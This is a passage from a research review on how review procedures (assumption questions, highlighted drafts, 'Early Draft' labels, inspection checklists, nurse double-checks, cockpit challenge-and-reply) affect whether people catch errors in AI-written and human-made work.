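Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested questions closer to those on a review form. Many AI systems now produce a plan listing the steps they propose to take, as well as a draft. Users can catch a misunderstanding early by checking the plan, but they can also approve it without checking, just as they can with a draft.

The researchers recruited 214 people through Prolific and gave each five writing tasks. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o had written every plan and draft beforehand, so everyone reviewed the same material. Three of the plans contained a planted error that carried over into the draft. One, for summarising customer reviews of an app, called for emphasising the positives, although many customers had complained. Another, for summarising a council meeting, left out the follow-up actions, which the task required. The third, which concerned a news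 article on when Anne Frank died, added steps about her resilience and her diary's symbolic importance, although the readers, who ran the Anne Frank House, needed only the new findings. The other two tasks, a library notice and a persuasive essay, had no planted error.

Participants read the plan and draft, rated how close they were to ready, went through the step assigned to their group, rated the work again and wrote feedback on it. The groups differed only in the step between the two ratings:

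| Group | What participants had to do | People |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption question | Choose at least one step of the plan and say what it assumes, by ticking ready-made options or writing an answer | 45 |
| What-if question | Pick the most critical step and describe what happens if it fails or changes | 50 |
| Both questions | Answer the assumption question, then the what-if question | 59 |
| No question | Click "Proceed" | 60 |

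The researchers compared the written feedback with the list of planted errors. They scored feedback as accurate if it identified the planted error, or if it raised no problem in a task without one.

Overreliance was lowest with the assumption question and highest with the what-if question. These two groups differed significantly (*p* = 0.008 after correction for multiple comparisons), but neither differed significantly from the people who got no question. Accuracy followed the same pattern. This is a reason to prefer the assumption question to the what-if question, but it does not show that either is better than a "Proceed" button. Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the assumption question "most effectively reduced overreliance".

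The groups of 45 to 60 people may have been too small to detect a real benefit. Also, even the people who got no question had to write feedback, knew that the researchers would assess its quality and could earn a bonus for it. Many office reviewers do less than that before they approve a draft, so the assumption question might help them more.

The wording of the ready-made answers may also have helped. GPT-4o wrote the options for the assumption question, and some of them nearly gave the error away. In the council task, the question about the last step offered the option "Action-items are not the focus of executive awareness", which mentions what the plan had left out. Reviewers who opened that question got a clue as well as a prompt to think. An organisation could not write such a clue on purpose unless it already knew where the errors were.

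The form accepted any answer. Participants could tick an option without consulting the customer reviews or the minutes, and they could answer the what-if question with just "No impact". Even so, in separate interviews with 12 people, Ghosh and colleagues observed that people often went back to the source material because of the questions, including some who had paid it little attention before. One participant realised while answering that the plan relied on information missing from the source. This is encouraging, but the discovery depended on the participant's curiosity.

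### A statistical model that contradicts the headline

In Appendix C, Ghosh and colleagues reanalysed accuracy with a mixed model, a regression that accounts for differences between tasks and participants and for each person answering five times. Its estimates put the groups in the reverse order.

| Group | Rank on unadjusted accuracy | Accuracy according to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption question | Highest | 33% |
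| Both questions | Second | 42% |
| No question | Third | 52% |
| What-if question | Lowest | 58% |

In the model, the odds of accurate feedback with the assumption question were 0.45 times the odds with no question (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.75). Taken literally, this means the question that supposedly worked best made reviewers considerably less accurate. Ghosh and colleagues report this figure in an appendix, but there they interpret it as a reduction in mistakes and call it consistent with the unadjusted results.

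A likely explanation is that the model's odds are for mistakes, although its labels refer to accurate answers. This would explain why the order is completely reversed. It would also explain why tasks with a planted error have higher odds of accuracy in the model, when people were less accurate on them in the unadjusted data. The model also associates open-minded thinking with less accurate feedback, and the opposite would make more sense.

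If the coding was reversed, accuracy was about 67% with the assumption question and 48% without it, and the odds of accurate feedback were 2.2 times as high with the question. That would be stronger evidence for the question than the simpler tests provide. If the labels are right, the question made feedback less accurate. The paper does not mention a coding error, so the reversal is an inference.

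The *p*-values in the appendix are also inconsistent. The 19-percentage-point gap between the assumption question and no question has a *p*-value of 0.33, but the odds ratio for the same two groups has a *p*-value of 0.002. A gap of only 9 points, between the assumption question and both questions together, has a lower *p*-value (0.06) than the 19-point gap. Until Ghosh and colleagues correct the analysis or publish data that let others repeat it, the model can't be used as evidence for or against the assumption question.

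According to the abstract, participants also considered the what-if question more helpful, but the ratings of the two questions did not differ significantly. People rated the combination as more helpful than either question alone, although it did not significantly improve their feedback. In the interviews, where each person tried all the single questions, six of the 12 people liked the assumption question best and four preferred the what-if question.

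### Telling reviewers to verify

Many organisations rely on a general instruction such as "Check AI output before use". *Confirmation Bias: A Challenge for Scalable Oversight* seems to show that this can make review worse. According to a summary in Columbia University's *aiX Weekly* (2026), a newsletter that an AI model compiles and a statistician reviews, the study found that reviewers "told to verify" AI output grew more confident in its answers, even wrong ones.

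The newsletter's longer entry describes a different procedure, in which the researchers told participants that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and participants then did their own online research. Their confidence in the system's answers rose after the research, even when those answers were wrong. The entry mentions no comparison between people who were told to verify and people who were not, so it does not support the conclusion that an instruction to verify backfires.

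The finding still matters for review questions because a person who starts with the AI's answer tends to search for that answer and notice whatever supports it. For example, a reviewer of the Scope 2 brief would look for 44,000 in the company's report and treat finding it as support. Asking the reviewer for the location-based total, instead of asking them to "verify this figure," prevents that kind of search.

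When participants saw arguments for both possible answers, they were also more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. This could help with a disputed conclusion, but the newsletter does not report how it affected accuracy when the model was right. In those cases, a good argument for the wrong answer might lead people to reject the correct one, which would offset some of the gain.

The same newsletter reports a much larger effect from a more elaborate procedure. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* describes 280 complete runs of AI-assisted economic research on four datasets. When several AI agents worked without constraints, 72% of runs had critical failures, such as invented findings, errors in the statistical specification or conclusions that the results didn't support. With structured human oversight, 16% did. The researchers registered their design in advance, which makes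 it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards.

Columbia University lists four principles behind the procedure: committing to decisions in advance, taking them in a set order, making people accountable, and directing their attention where it is needed. The first two would stop a reviewer from adjusting a standard to fit a result they have already seen. The comparison changed the whole research process at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from questions put to a reviewer and how much from constraints on the AI agents. It also cannot show how the procedure would compare with an ordinary "please check this". The 16% that remained is also substantial for work intended for publication.

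### Highlighting doubtful passages

Another approach is to mark the places where an error is likely. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes a field experiment with business researchers at the consulting company Accenture. They had 70 hours to write executive summaries of two company profiles and could use as much of a ChatGPT draft as they liked. The instructions asked them to find and cite sources, as in their normal work.

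One group received the draft with possibly untrue statements highlighted in orange and omitted information listed below it in blue. A second group saw the same markings plus purple highlighting on text that matched the prompt and other sources. A control group saw no markings. The researchers prepared the highlights using both algorithms and human work because the tool was still hypothetical.

Staff without highlights missed more errors than those with them, by 31% on the first summary and 10% on the second. The effect on omissions was larger:

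| Markings on the draft | Omissions detected | Extra time compared with no markings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | – |
| Likely errors and omissions | 54% | No significant difference |
| Likely errors, omissions and correct text | 48% | 43% on the first summary, 61% on the second |

Adding the purple highlights brought no visible benefit, and staff took much longer. They may have spent time reading passages that the tool had already marked as sound.

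The improvement on omissions is less surprising given that the missing information was printed below the draft, so reviewers only had to decide whether to add it. A real tool would also overlook some errors, and reviewers might trust those passages more because they weren't highlighted. The researchers left some planted errors unhighlighted to test reviewers' attention, but the article doesn't report those results separately. They would have shown whether highlights make people more careful in general or only draw their attention to the coloured text. The article also omits the number of participants, so readers can't judge how precise the percentages are.

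The final summaries were 60% to 80% identical to ChatGPT's text on a measure of similarity. Staff without highlights were about as likely as the others to agree that they had become more aware of the types of error to look for. Asking reviewers how vigilant they feel is evidently a poor substitute for counting the errors they catch.

### Labels on the draft

A label can also tell reviewers how finished a piece of work is. Atlassian, which sells teamwork software, ran an experiment in which 903 office workers each reviewed a proposal for a self-help website meant to reduce requests for IT support. The proposal had two planted flaws. It contained no plan for getting employees to use the site, and it measured success by visits instead of by a fall in support requests.

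Reviewers saw either a rough version or one that AI had polished, with the same planted flaws in both. Those who saw the polished version were 22% less likely to notice the missing plan, 15% less likely to notice the faulty measure, and 18% less willing to offer feedback. This fits the theory that people mistake smooth writing for a sign of quality.

Reviewers of the polished version spent 62% longer than reviewers of the rough version, so they did not miss the flaws by hurrying. They also read 31% more slowly. The two figures imply that the polished version was about 10% to 25% longer, and the added words may have helped hide the flaws. If reviewers spend much of their time working through business prose, reading time is a poor measure of how much they check.

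A third group saw the polished version with the words "Status: Early Draft" and an explicit request for feedback. They were as willing to criticise it as the group that saw the rough version, and 21% considered the proposal highly finished, compared with 37% for the polished version without the label. Atlassian concludes that a label "almost entirely" removes the effect of polish. However, it also reports that reviewers of the unlabelled polished version were 2.5 times as likely to consider it finished as reviewers of the rough version, which puts the rough version's share at about 15%, still below the 21% for the labelled one.

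Atlassian doesn't report what share of flaws reviewers caught in the labelled version. Reviewers can become more willing to criticise without recognising more faults. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the label from that of the request for feedback that came with it. An organisation could try the label with little effort, but it has no evidence yet that reviewers would miss fewer flaws.

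Managers and people aged 46 or over found the flaws about as often in the polished version as in the rough one. Atlassian attributes this to their experience. If that is right, knowing what such a proposal should contain protects a reviewer better than suspicion of polished writing does. But the researchers could not assign experience at random, and these groups may differ from younger staff in other ways.

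### Whether the prompt required an outside fact

All these measures added a step before approval, but only some required the reviewer to supply a fact that was not in the draft.

| Measure | What the reviewer had to supply | Did it require a specific outside fact? |
|---|---|---|
| Forcing prompts (Buçinca and colleagues) | A click, a first choice or a 30-second wait | No |
| Explanations as questions (Danry and colleagues) | A judgement of a statement's logic | No |
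| Partial explanations (De Jong and colleagues) | A solution to a puzzle or a corrected text | No |
| Assumption and what-if questions (Ghosh and colleagues) | A ticked option or a few words | No |
| Online research (*Confirmation Bias*) | A judgement after searching | No, though people consulted outside sources |
| Structured oversight (*(Human) Attention*) | Decisions at set points in the research | Not reported |
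| Highlighted passages (MIT Sloan Management Review) | A finished summary with references | No, though every group had to seek sources |
| "Early Draft" label (Atlassian) | Feedback on the proposal | No |

None of the eight measures is known to have required a specific fact from outside the draft before approval. In two cases people consulted outside sources, but the researchers did not compare reviewers who had to record what they found with reviewers who didn't have to. The experiments therefore offer at most indirect evidence for questions that ask for such a fact, and their modest and mixed results do not count against those questions either.

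The assumption question comes closest to being useful for the Scope 2 brief. A knowledgeable reviewer who is asked what the comparison between 50,000 and 44,000 tonnes assumes might answer that both figures use the same method. That is the right thing to check, but the reviewer can name it without opening the company's report. The form would accept the answer, and the brief would go out with the false 12% fall. A second question, asking which method each table uses, would require the reviewer to check the report.

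Ghosh and colleagues' council task contains an unplanned example. The AI's draft says the council passed the motion "unanimously", but the minutes record only that the motion carried. The researchers scored feedback against their list of planted errors, so a participant who noticed this but overlooked the missing follow-up actions would have counted as missing the fault. Neither the assumption question nor the what-if question directs reviewers to the word "unanimously". A reviewer who had to copy the vote's result from the minutes would have written "motion carries" and found nothing there about a unanimous vote.

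## Experiments with checklists and guided reading on human-made work

The closest evidence on questions that request facts comes from studies of people checking one another's work. Software engineers, journal editors and auditing researchers have run trials that varied reviewers' instructions, lists or training. Standard checklists did badly in several of these trials.

### Questions that a "yes" cannot answer

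Review questions that require a lookup date back at least to *Active Design Reviews* (Parnas and Weiss, 1985), which described how the US Naval Research Laboratory reviewed a new design for the flight software of the Navy's A-7E aircraft. In a conventional design review, reviewers received a mass of documents a few weeks ahead, read what they could, then sat through a presentation by the designers. Parnas and Weiss complained that reviewers who felt intimidated or had only a vague idea of their job could avoid embarrassment by saying nothing.

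In Parnas and Weiss's design reviews, the designers wrote questions that reviewers had to answer from the documentation. One questionnaire asked, for each function of a software module, "Which assumptions tell you that this function can be implemented as described?" Parnas and Weiss decided against asking whether any assumption justified the function, because reviewers could too easily say yes. The designers read the completed questionnaires and could ask reviewers to defend their answers.

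For example, one function reported whether the aircraft's system was in a particular mode. The designers listed the assumption that the system changed mode instantaneously. If they had forgotten to list it, a reviewer looking for the function's assumptions should have wondered what it would report halfway through a change, and so could have found the gap without suspecting one beforehand.

Parnas and Weiss did not always follow their own rule. Another item on the same questionnaire asked whether the assumptions described the function's effects on other functions, which a reviewer could answer with a yes.

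The answers to their questions were also in the documents under review. This worked because the designers had stated their intentions twice, as assumptions and as descriptions of functions, so that a reader could compare the two. It would work less well on an AI draft if the AI had written both the claim and the assumptions behind it, since they could be consistent and both be wrong.

Parnas and Weiss believed they found many more errors than a conventional review would have, but they reported no controlled comparison. They also chose reviewers by expertise, divided the work among them and replaced one large meeting with several small ones, so nobody can tell how much the questions contributed.

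### Three ways of reading a specification

*Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections* (Porter, Votta and Basili, 1995) reports a controlled experiment on three ways of reading requirements specifications, which set out what a program must do. In ad hoc reading, reviewers look for faults however they like. In checklist reading, they also have a list of questions, such as "Are all interfaces clearly defined?" In scenario-based reading, each reviewer follows a step-by-step procedure for finding one class of fault, and teammates follow different procedures. Some steps were yes-or-no questions, while others told the reviewer to identify something in the document, such as a required level of precision.

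The reviewers were 48 graduate students working in teams of three. Porter and Votta later repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at the telecommunications company Lucent Technologies (*Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*). Each team inspected two specifications, a 24-page one for monitoring the water level in a steam generator and a 31-page one for a car's cruise control. The researchers knew of 42 faults in the first and 26 in the second. They had not planted these faults, which were either in the original documents or introduced by accident when the researchers adapted them.

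Reviewers read alone for up to two hours and then met as a team to agree on a list of faults. These are the average shares of known faults on the teams' final lists, calculated from the results for individual teams:

| Method | What each reviewer received | Students | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | A list of fault types | 37% | 25% |
| Checklist | The fault types and detailed questions about them | 33% | 16% |
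| Scenario | The fault types and a procedure for finding one class of fault | 51% | 38% |

The choice of method made a statistically significant difference in both groups. Professionals did significantly worse with the checklist than without one. Porter and Votta mention this in their results but conclude only that the checklist was "no more effective" than ad hoc reading.

The professionals' figures rest on only four inspections per method, and one team did two of the four scenario inspections. Teams that began with scenarios also had to keep using them, because the researchers feared they would carry the procedures over to another method. The results for scenarios may therefore reflect the skill of those teams rather than the method.

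Porter and Votta did not report false alarms either, although their form had a place to mark them. The scenarios may have helped reviewers recognise faults, or they may have made reviewers more willing to write things down. Either effect would raise the share of known faults that reviewers listed.

On average, the team meetings produced no net gain in faults found. Teams of professionals found new faults amounting to 5.0% of the total during meetings but lost 6.7% that a member had already found. For students, the figures were 3.9% and 7.2%. Porter and Votta suggest that colleagues may have talked a reviewer out of an objection, or that the reviewer could no longer reconstruct it. An organisation that discusses AI drafts in meetings should therefore keep each reviewer's written answers, so that no objection is lost unless someone decides to drop it.

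### Whether producing something helps

Lanubile and Visaggio (1997), in *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*, repeated the comparison independently with the original researchers' materials. They found no evidence that scenarios improved performance, but confirmed that meetings did not raise the share of faults found. They had trouble applying the materials in their own setting, which they attributed to differences in culture and skills. If a procedure helps only readers with certain training, a form that worked elsewhere may not work for an organisation's own reviewers.

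Perspective-based reading goes further than most scenarios because the reviewer has to produce something from the document. A reviewer reading as a tester derives test cases from the specification, one reading as a user writes use cases (descriptions of how someone would use the system), and one reading as a designer sketches a design. A test case has to state what the program should do, so a missing or ambiguous requirement should stop the reviewer. Someone else can also check what the reviewer produced. For the Scope 2 brief, a comparable task would be to rebuild the small table behind the 12% fall, with the original heading above each number.

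A scenario usually gives the reviewer a narrower job than a checklist does, along with instructions for doing it. Lanubile and Calefato (2004), in *Assessing the Impact of Active Guidance for Defect Detection*, point out that most earlier experiments compared a generic checklist with specific scenarios, so they could not separate the effect of the narrower job from that of the instructions, or "active guidance". In their experiment, 43 graduate students used either perspective-based scenarios or checklists focused on the same perspectives, so that only the active guidance differed. The researchers found no evidence that it affected how many defects the students found or how efficiently they found them. The students also accepted the focused checklists more readily than the scenarios.

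This result weakens the case for requiring reviewers to produce something before they approve. It suggests that the advantage in Porter and colleagues' experiment may have come from giving each reader a narrow job. If so, a short list of well-chosen questions would work as well as a detailed procedure. But 43 students are too few to rule out a moderate benefit from the guidance. The guidance also directed them only within a document, and it may matter more when it sends reviewers to a source they wouldn't otherwise open.

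The choice of perspective may matter less than its advocates hoped. When 30 graduate students read as users, testers or designers, the three groups found similar faults at similar rates. A manager who gives three people the same brief but different roles can't count on them to notice different things.

In usage-based reading, reviewers follow use cases ranked by their importance to the system's users. Thelin, Andersson and colleagues (2004) report in *A replicated experiment of usage-based and checklist-based reading* that reviewers in the original experiment who read this way were more effective and efficient than checklist readers at finding the faults most critical to users. Reviewers using this method on an AI-generated brief would start with the figures on which someone will base a decision, even if they appear on the last page.

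### Instructions and checklists in code review

Hatton (2008), in *Testing the value of checklists in code inspections*, analysed 308 inspections of the same piece of code and found no statistically significant benefit from checklists. With that many inspections, a large benefit would probably have been detectable, at least for that checklist and that code.

*Less is More* (2022) tested checklists that focused on one kind of fault, security vulnerabilities. Researchers instructed some developers to focus on security during a code review, and gave others the same instruction plus a security checklist. The instruction helped developers find vulnerabilities, but the checklist brought no further improvement, even when the researchers had tailored it strictly to the change under review. They recommend keeping reviews simple and using the instruction alone.

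Unlike the general advice to "check AI output before use", the instruction names a kind of fault. A developer checking whether code does its job may not be thinking about attackers, and one sentence can prompt them to. On the Scope 2 brief, "Look for figures that use different definitions" might likewise catch many of the faults that a longer form would. But the writer has to know which kind of fault to name, and a reviewer can follow the instruction without opening the company's report.

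Some evidence does favor checklists. *Less is More* acknowledges earlier studies in which checklist readers found more issues than ad hoc readers. How well a list works may also depend on how difficult the material is. Gonçalves and colleagues explored this possibility in research on explicit review strategies and cognitive load, the demand a task makes on working memory. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), a survey of the field, concludes that checklists help in complex reviews but may reduce performance in simpler ones. One plausible reason is that a list saves reviewers of a complicated change from having to remember what is left to check, while for a three-line change it only adds work.

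According to the same survey, working-memory capacity also affects how well reviewers find "delocalised" defects, which are spread over several places in the code. The Scope 2 error resembles these because each figure is correct on its own and the error comes from combining them. A reviewer who reaches the second table may have forgotten the heading of the first. If the form has them write both headings side by side, they don't need to remember it.

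The survey reports that files shown early in a code review attract a disproportionate share of the comments. Reviewers checking forty figures in the order of the draft would probably also give the early ones more attention, so an organisation could vary the order or put the most important figures first.

A form that prescribes every step may also clash with the way skilled people work. *Code Review Comprehension* (2025) observed and then interviewed reviewers whom colleagues had recommended as excellent. As these reviewers worked to understand a change, they chose each step according to what they had learned so far. A form can allow for this by specifying which facts reviewers must supply and leaving them mostly free to decide how to find those facts. It would still need to set the order where order matters, such as having reviewers look up a total before they see the one in the draft.

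### Planted errors in medical papers

Peer reviewers read papers submitted to a journal and advise the editor on whether to publish them. The *BMJ*, a general medical journal, ran a trial to test whether training improves their reviews. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) compared reviewers who attended a workshop, reviewers who received a self-taught package about what editors want, and a control group. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) analysed which errors the trial's 607 reviewers noticed and missed.

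Each reviewer was meant to assess three papers, each containing nine major errors. On the first paper, before any training, reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors, or 29%. Across all groups, they found an average of 2.71 on the second paper and 3.0 on the third. So reviewers who had the relevant expertise and knew their job was to criticise still missed about two-thirds of the major errors.

Reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, a flaw in the way a clinical trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who recommended rejecting a paper identified it, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers. Errors about a study's context were among those they missed most often.

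According to a summary by ASAPbio, which promotes open publishing in the life sciences, both trained groups found significantly more major errors than the control group soon after training, but the benefit was no longer apparent six months later. Training did not change how long people spent on a review, but it made them more likely to recommend rejection. Since all the papers contained serious errors, the researchers could not tell whether trained reviewers would also have rejected more papers that were sound. Part of the improvement may therefore reflect a greater readiness to find fault.

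The trial varied the training but not the review questions, so it offers no direct evidence about their wording. It does show how much an expert can miss in an open-ended review. It also suggests a reason to put guidance on the form, where reviewers see it every time, instead of relying on earlier training.

Cochrane, which assembles evidence on health questions, reviewed ten studies and found that emails asking peer reviewers to check the items on reporting checklists probably have little or no effect on how completely papers report their methods and results. This conclusion rests on two studies covering 421 manuscripts, and it doesn't address whether reviewers caught errors. An email is also easier to ignore than a blank field that blocks approval. Still, managers should expect little from sending reviewers a list of things to bear in mind.

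### When a checklist made auditors less suspicious

In all these fields a poor checklist mostly wasted effort, with the possible exception of Porter and Votta's professionals. Auditing researchers found clearer signs of harm. In *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, Asare and Wright (2004) gave 69 auditors a real fraud case in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission had taken action. The auditors had to assess the risk of fraud and plan procedures to investigate it. Some had a standard checklist of risk factors, based on the categories in an American auditing standard, and others had none. Independently, some had a standard audit programme, a ready-made list of procedures, while others started from scratch.

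Auditors with the checklist rated the risk of fraud lower than those without it. Auditors with the standard programme designed less effective procedures than those without it and were no more willing to consult fraud specialists. The study judged the procedures against a benchmark that a panel of experts had validated.

The lower ratings could do harm indirectly. Auditors who rated the risk higher did not plan better procedures, but they were more inclined to consult a specialist. An auditor reassured by the checklist may therefore be less likely to call in someone who could recognise the fraud. Similarly, a reviewer of the Scope 2 brief who feels satisfied after completing a general form might not send the figures to a colleague who knows emissions accounting.

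Pincus had found a similar result in 1989 with a questionnaire of "red flags", or warning signs of fraud. Auditors who used it did worse at assessing a fraud than those who didn't use it.

Asare and Wright used a single, fraudulent case, so a lower rating was always a worse one. At an honest company, the same checklist might have spared auditors some false alarms. Their experiment therefore can't show whether the checklist reduced sensitivity or only raised the response threshold. Either way, auditors are more likely to miss fraud when it is present.

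### How a list narrows attention

The usual explanation is that people look for what is on a list and stop looking for anything else. Fraud checklists show how this leaves gaps. *The effect of alternative fraud model use on auditors' fraud risk judgments* (2015) explains that auditing standards focus almost entirely on the "fraud triangle" of pressure, opportunity and rationalisation. A later model adds capability, meaning the skills and position needed to carry out the fraud. An auditor whose list covers only the triangle isn't prompted to consider capability, and may not notice the omission because finishing the list makes the assessment feel complete.

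Checklists can narrow attention, but this matters less for surgeons and pilots, who use them to avoid skipping known steps. A reviewer of an AI draft is often looking for a fault nobody has foreseen. An AI model that reviews drafts criterion by criterion could miss the same kinds of faults as a person with a checklist.

Auditors may also go wrong through dilution, in which irrelevant information weakens the influence of relevant information on a judgement. When an auditor combines the answers to a long checklist into one rating, nineteen reassuring answers can outweigh a single alarming one. Accounting researchers found more dilution among auditors they gave a decision aid than among auditors working unaided, even when the risk of fraud was high. Asare and Wright's result fits either explanation.

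Porter and Votta's data are evidence against the simplest version of the narrowing theory. Porter and Votta estimated that the scenarios covered fewer than half of the known faults, yet student teams using them found 51% on average, and one team found 74% of the faults in the water-level specification. These readers must have noticed faults that their procedures did not cover, so people with a narrow assignment can evidently still notice other faults, at least when they have to read the whole document.

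The inspectors and auditors may have differed because they had to give different kinds of answers. The inspectors listed faults one by one, so a sound page did not offset a fault on another, while the auditors had to reach an overall judgement. If that explains the difference, a review form should not let good answers compensate for bad ones. For example, one mismatched definition should hold up the brief even if its other figures are correct.

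People who favour checklists can reply that researchers mostly tested generic ones. A list drawn from an auditing standard or several companies' old checklists may contain nothing relevant to the case being reviewed, so its failure is weak evidence against a list written for one kind of document. The trials partly support this reply. In Porter and colleagues' experiment, the specific procedures beat the generic list. Lanubile and Calefato's focused checklists did about as well as scenarios, but they weren't compared with a generic list, so we can't tell whether the focus helped.

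But Lanubile and Visaggio failed to reproduce the advantage of specific procedures, and in *Less is More* a checklist tailored to the change under review gave no benefit beyond a plain instruction. Making a list more specific therefore doesn't reliably make it better. One possible reason is that a reviewer can follow a tailored item to the right line and tick the item without understanding what is wrong with that line.

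None of these trials compared a checklist that accepts ticks with one that requires a fact from an independent source. Their conditions also differed from ordinary approval of AI drafts in ways that could matter. The specifications averaged more than one known fault per page in one case and nearly one in the other, and the inspectors only had to find them. Someone who approves AI-written briefs all week may meet a serious fault only occasionally and wants to get the work out. A careful reader could also find many of the faults in the inspection trials from the document alone, unlike the false 12% fall.

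## Observations of checks in hospitals, cockpits, software teams and publishing

Most reviewers in an experiment are answering its questions for the first time, whereas nurses and pilots repeat the same checks several times a day for years and learn which answers let them move on. Researchers have watched these checks on hospital wards and in airliners, but for code and research papers written with AI help, they have mostly had to rely on the records reviewers left.

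### Double-checking medicines

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain medicines before the first nurse gives them. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose from the prescription and the patient's record. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, such as the dose they calculated.

Suppose a doctor prescribes 15 milligrams of a drug per kilogram for a 12-kilogram child. The right dose is 180 milligrams, but a nurse misreads the weight as 21 kilograms and prepares 315. If she asks a colleague, "Twenty-one kilos, so 315 milligrams, all right?", the colleague can confirm the multiplication and agree. A colleague who calculates the dose from the weight on the chart will get 180, and both nurses will know something is wrong.

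*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and Raban, 2021) measured how often each kind of check happens. Observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients on nine wards of a children's hospital, and recorded every check as it took place. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. To find errors, a reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose compared the observations with the patients' medical records.

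| What the nurses did when policy required a double-check | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent double-check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed double-check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

Nurses completed double-checks for more than 93% of these doses, but in almost every case the first nurse had told the second something that could sway the result. Counting completed checks would therefore have overstated how often nurses followed the policy.

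Where policy required a double-check, doses that got one were not significantly less likely to involve an error (odds ratio 0.89, confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). Westbrook and colleagues conclude that primed checks brought no benefit over a single nurse checking alone. The data are a little less definite, since the interval includes a reduction of about a third in the odds of an error. The comparison also depends on the 231 doses that nurses did not fully double-check, and those doses or nurses may have been unusual. Only 36 checks were independent, which is too few to show whether independence would have helped.

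Nurses also double-checked 416 of the 1,577 doses for which policy left the choice to them. Errors were less likely with these voluntary checks (odds ratio 0.71, interval 0.54 to 0.95) and potentially less serious. A nurse who asks for an optional check may have a real doubt, and her colleague may look harder as a result. But nurses who ask may also be more careful in general, and so might have made fewer errors anyway.

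A double-check took 6.4 minutes on average. At that rate, the 3,296 primed checks used about 350 hours of nursing time.

Other studies do little to settle whether independent checks work better. A 2020 systematic review by Koyama and colleagues found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Only three of the studies they reviewed reported whether and how they had distinguished independent checks from primed ones. A more recent review, *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, warns that a documented check was not necessarily independent or attentive. The reasons it lists for nurses departing from the procedure include interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check is unnecessary.

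Hospital staff commonly learn to ask patients "What is your name?" instead of "Are you Mr Smith?", because a drowsy or anxious patient may say yes to any name. The nurse must still compare the reply with the wristband and the medical record, and people often miss a mismatch between those two. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with planted errors, only 60% of the participating nurses, healthcare assistants and physicians noticed that the name on the wristband differed from the name in the electronic record. They carried out a median of one of the seven items in the double-check. People may take more care with a real patient, but the result suggests that a well-worded question achieves little if nobody checks the answer.

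### Answering with the value instead of "checked"

Airline pilots usually set up the aircraft from memory and then use a checklist to check their work. One pilot reads an item aloud (the "challenge"), and the other is supposed to look at the control or instrument and reply with its status.

In their 1993 field study *Cockpit Checklists*, Degani and Wiener observed 42 crews on 72 flights at a major American airline. They took no notes during the flights and did not tell the crews exactly what they were studying. Often the pilot at the controls gave the proper reply as soon as he heard the challenge, without verifying the setting. Some of the pilots who read out the items kept their eyes on the card and did not cross-check their partner. Others called several items at once and got several replies at once. Some recited the whole list from memory, touching the card but leaving it in its slot.

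Many of the checklists accepted replies such as "set", "checked" or "completed". One pilot complained in an incident report that such words "can be said too easily". He suggested replying with what the instrument shows, for example "Altimeters—30.10", which he argued takes no longer. Degani and Wiener adopted the idea in their first design guideline, under which a reply should give the item's status or value. They also recommended putting the most critical items near the top, where crews are most likely to reach them before an interruption.

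Degani and Wiener also describe an accident in which this kind of reply failed. Delta Air Lines Flight 1141 crashed shortly after leaving Dallas-Fort Worth because the crew had not extended the flaps and slats, the wing surfaces that provide extra lift at low speed. The cockpit recorder picked up the second officer's challenge, "flaps", and the first officer's reply, "fifteen, fifteen, green light". The reply gave all the specific values the checklist required for the flap handle, the flap indicator and the slat light. But investigators measured less than a second between challenge and reply, which left little time to look at anything.

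Asking for a value therefore helps most when the reviewer can't predict it. Pilots have to find out the altimeter setting because it changes with the weather, but the crew already expected to give the flap reply. Review forms for AI drafts can develop the same weakness. If nearly every brief uses location-based emissions, reviewers will soon write "location-based" without opening the company's report. A fact that differs between drafts, such as the total at the foot of the table, would be harder to guess.

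Many of the pilots Degani and Wiener interviewed said they had at some time looked at a wrong setting, seen it as right and replied that it was. Having reviewers copy a table's heading word for word should make this kind of mistake less likely.

By 2010, at least some airlines required pilots to give numbers in their checklist replies (Dismukes and Berman, 2010, *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*). Berman, an airline pilot, observed 60 flights at three airlines and recorded 194 departures from checklist procedures. In 43 of them, a pilot replied without looking, replied before looking or reported a wrong setting as right. In others, the pilot said "set" where the procedure called for a number. Nobody had rejected the vague answer, so the requirement had lapsed in practice. A computer form can reject "set" in a field meant for a number, but it can't verify that the number came from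 the source.

Dismukes and Berman estimate that pilots went wrong on well under 1% of the occasions when they could have. Crews caught or corrected only 14% of the departures from checklist procedure, perhaps because such departures rarely have consequences. Dismukes and Berman traced the consequences on about half of the flights and found that 89% of all departures from procedure, including those outside the checklists, had no discernible outcome beyond slightly weaker safeguards. A pilot who doesn't look almost always has a safe flight anyway, so pilots learn from experience to treat looking as unnecessary. A reviewer whose last fifty unchecked briefs were sound learns the same lesson.

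Rank also affected how often pilots caught each other's departures from procedure. Captains caught 28% when monitoring a first officer, while first officers caught 12% when monitoring a captain. Junior analysts reviewing a director's brief may be just as reluctant to speak up. Having them enter last year's location-based total on a form may make this easier, since they only have to write "51,000" and someone else can notice the conflict.

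Berman observed alone and judged where pilots were looking from the direction of their heads, so he will have missed some who faced an instrument without reading it. Neither cockpit study compared crews who answered with values to crews who answered "checked", so neither measured how the guideline to answer with values affects errors. That guideline rests on incident reports and on reasoning about how people behave.

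### A signature as evidence of review

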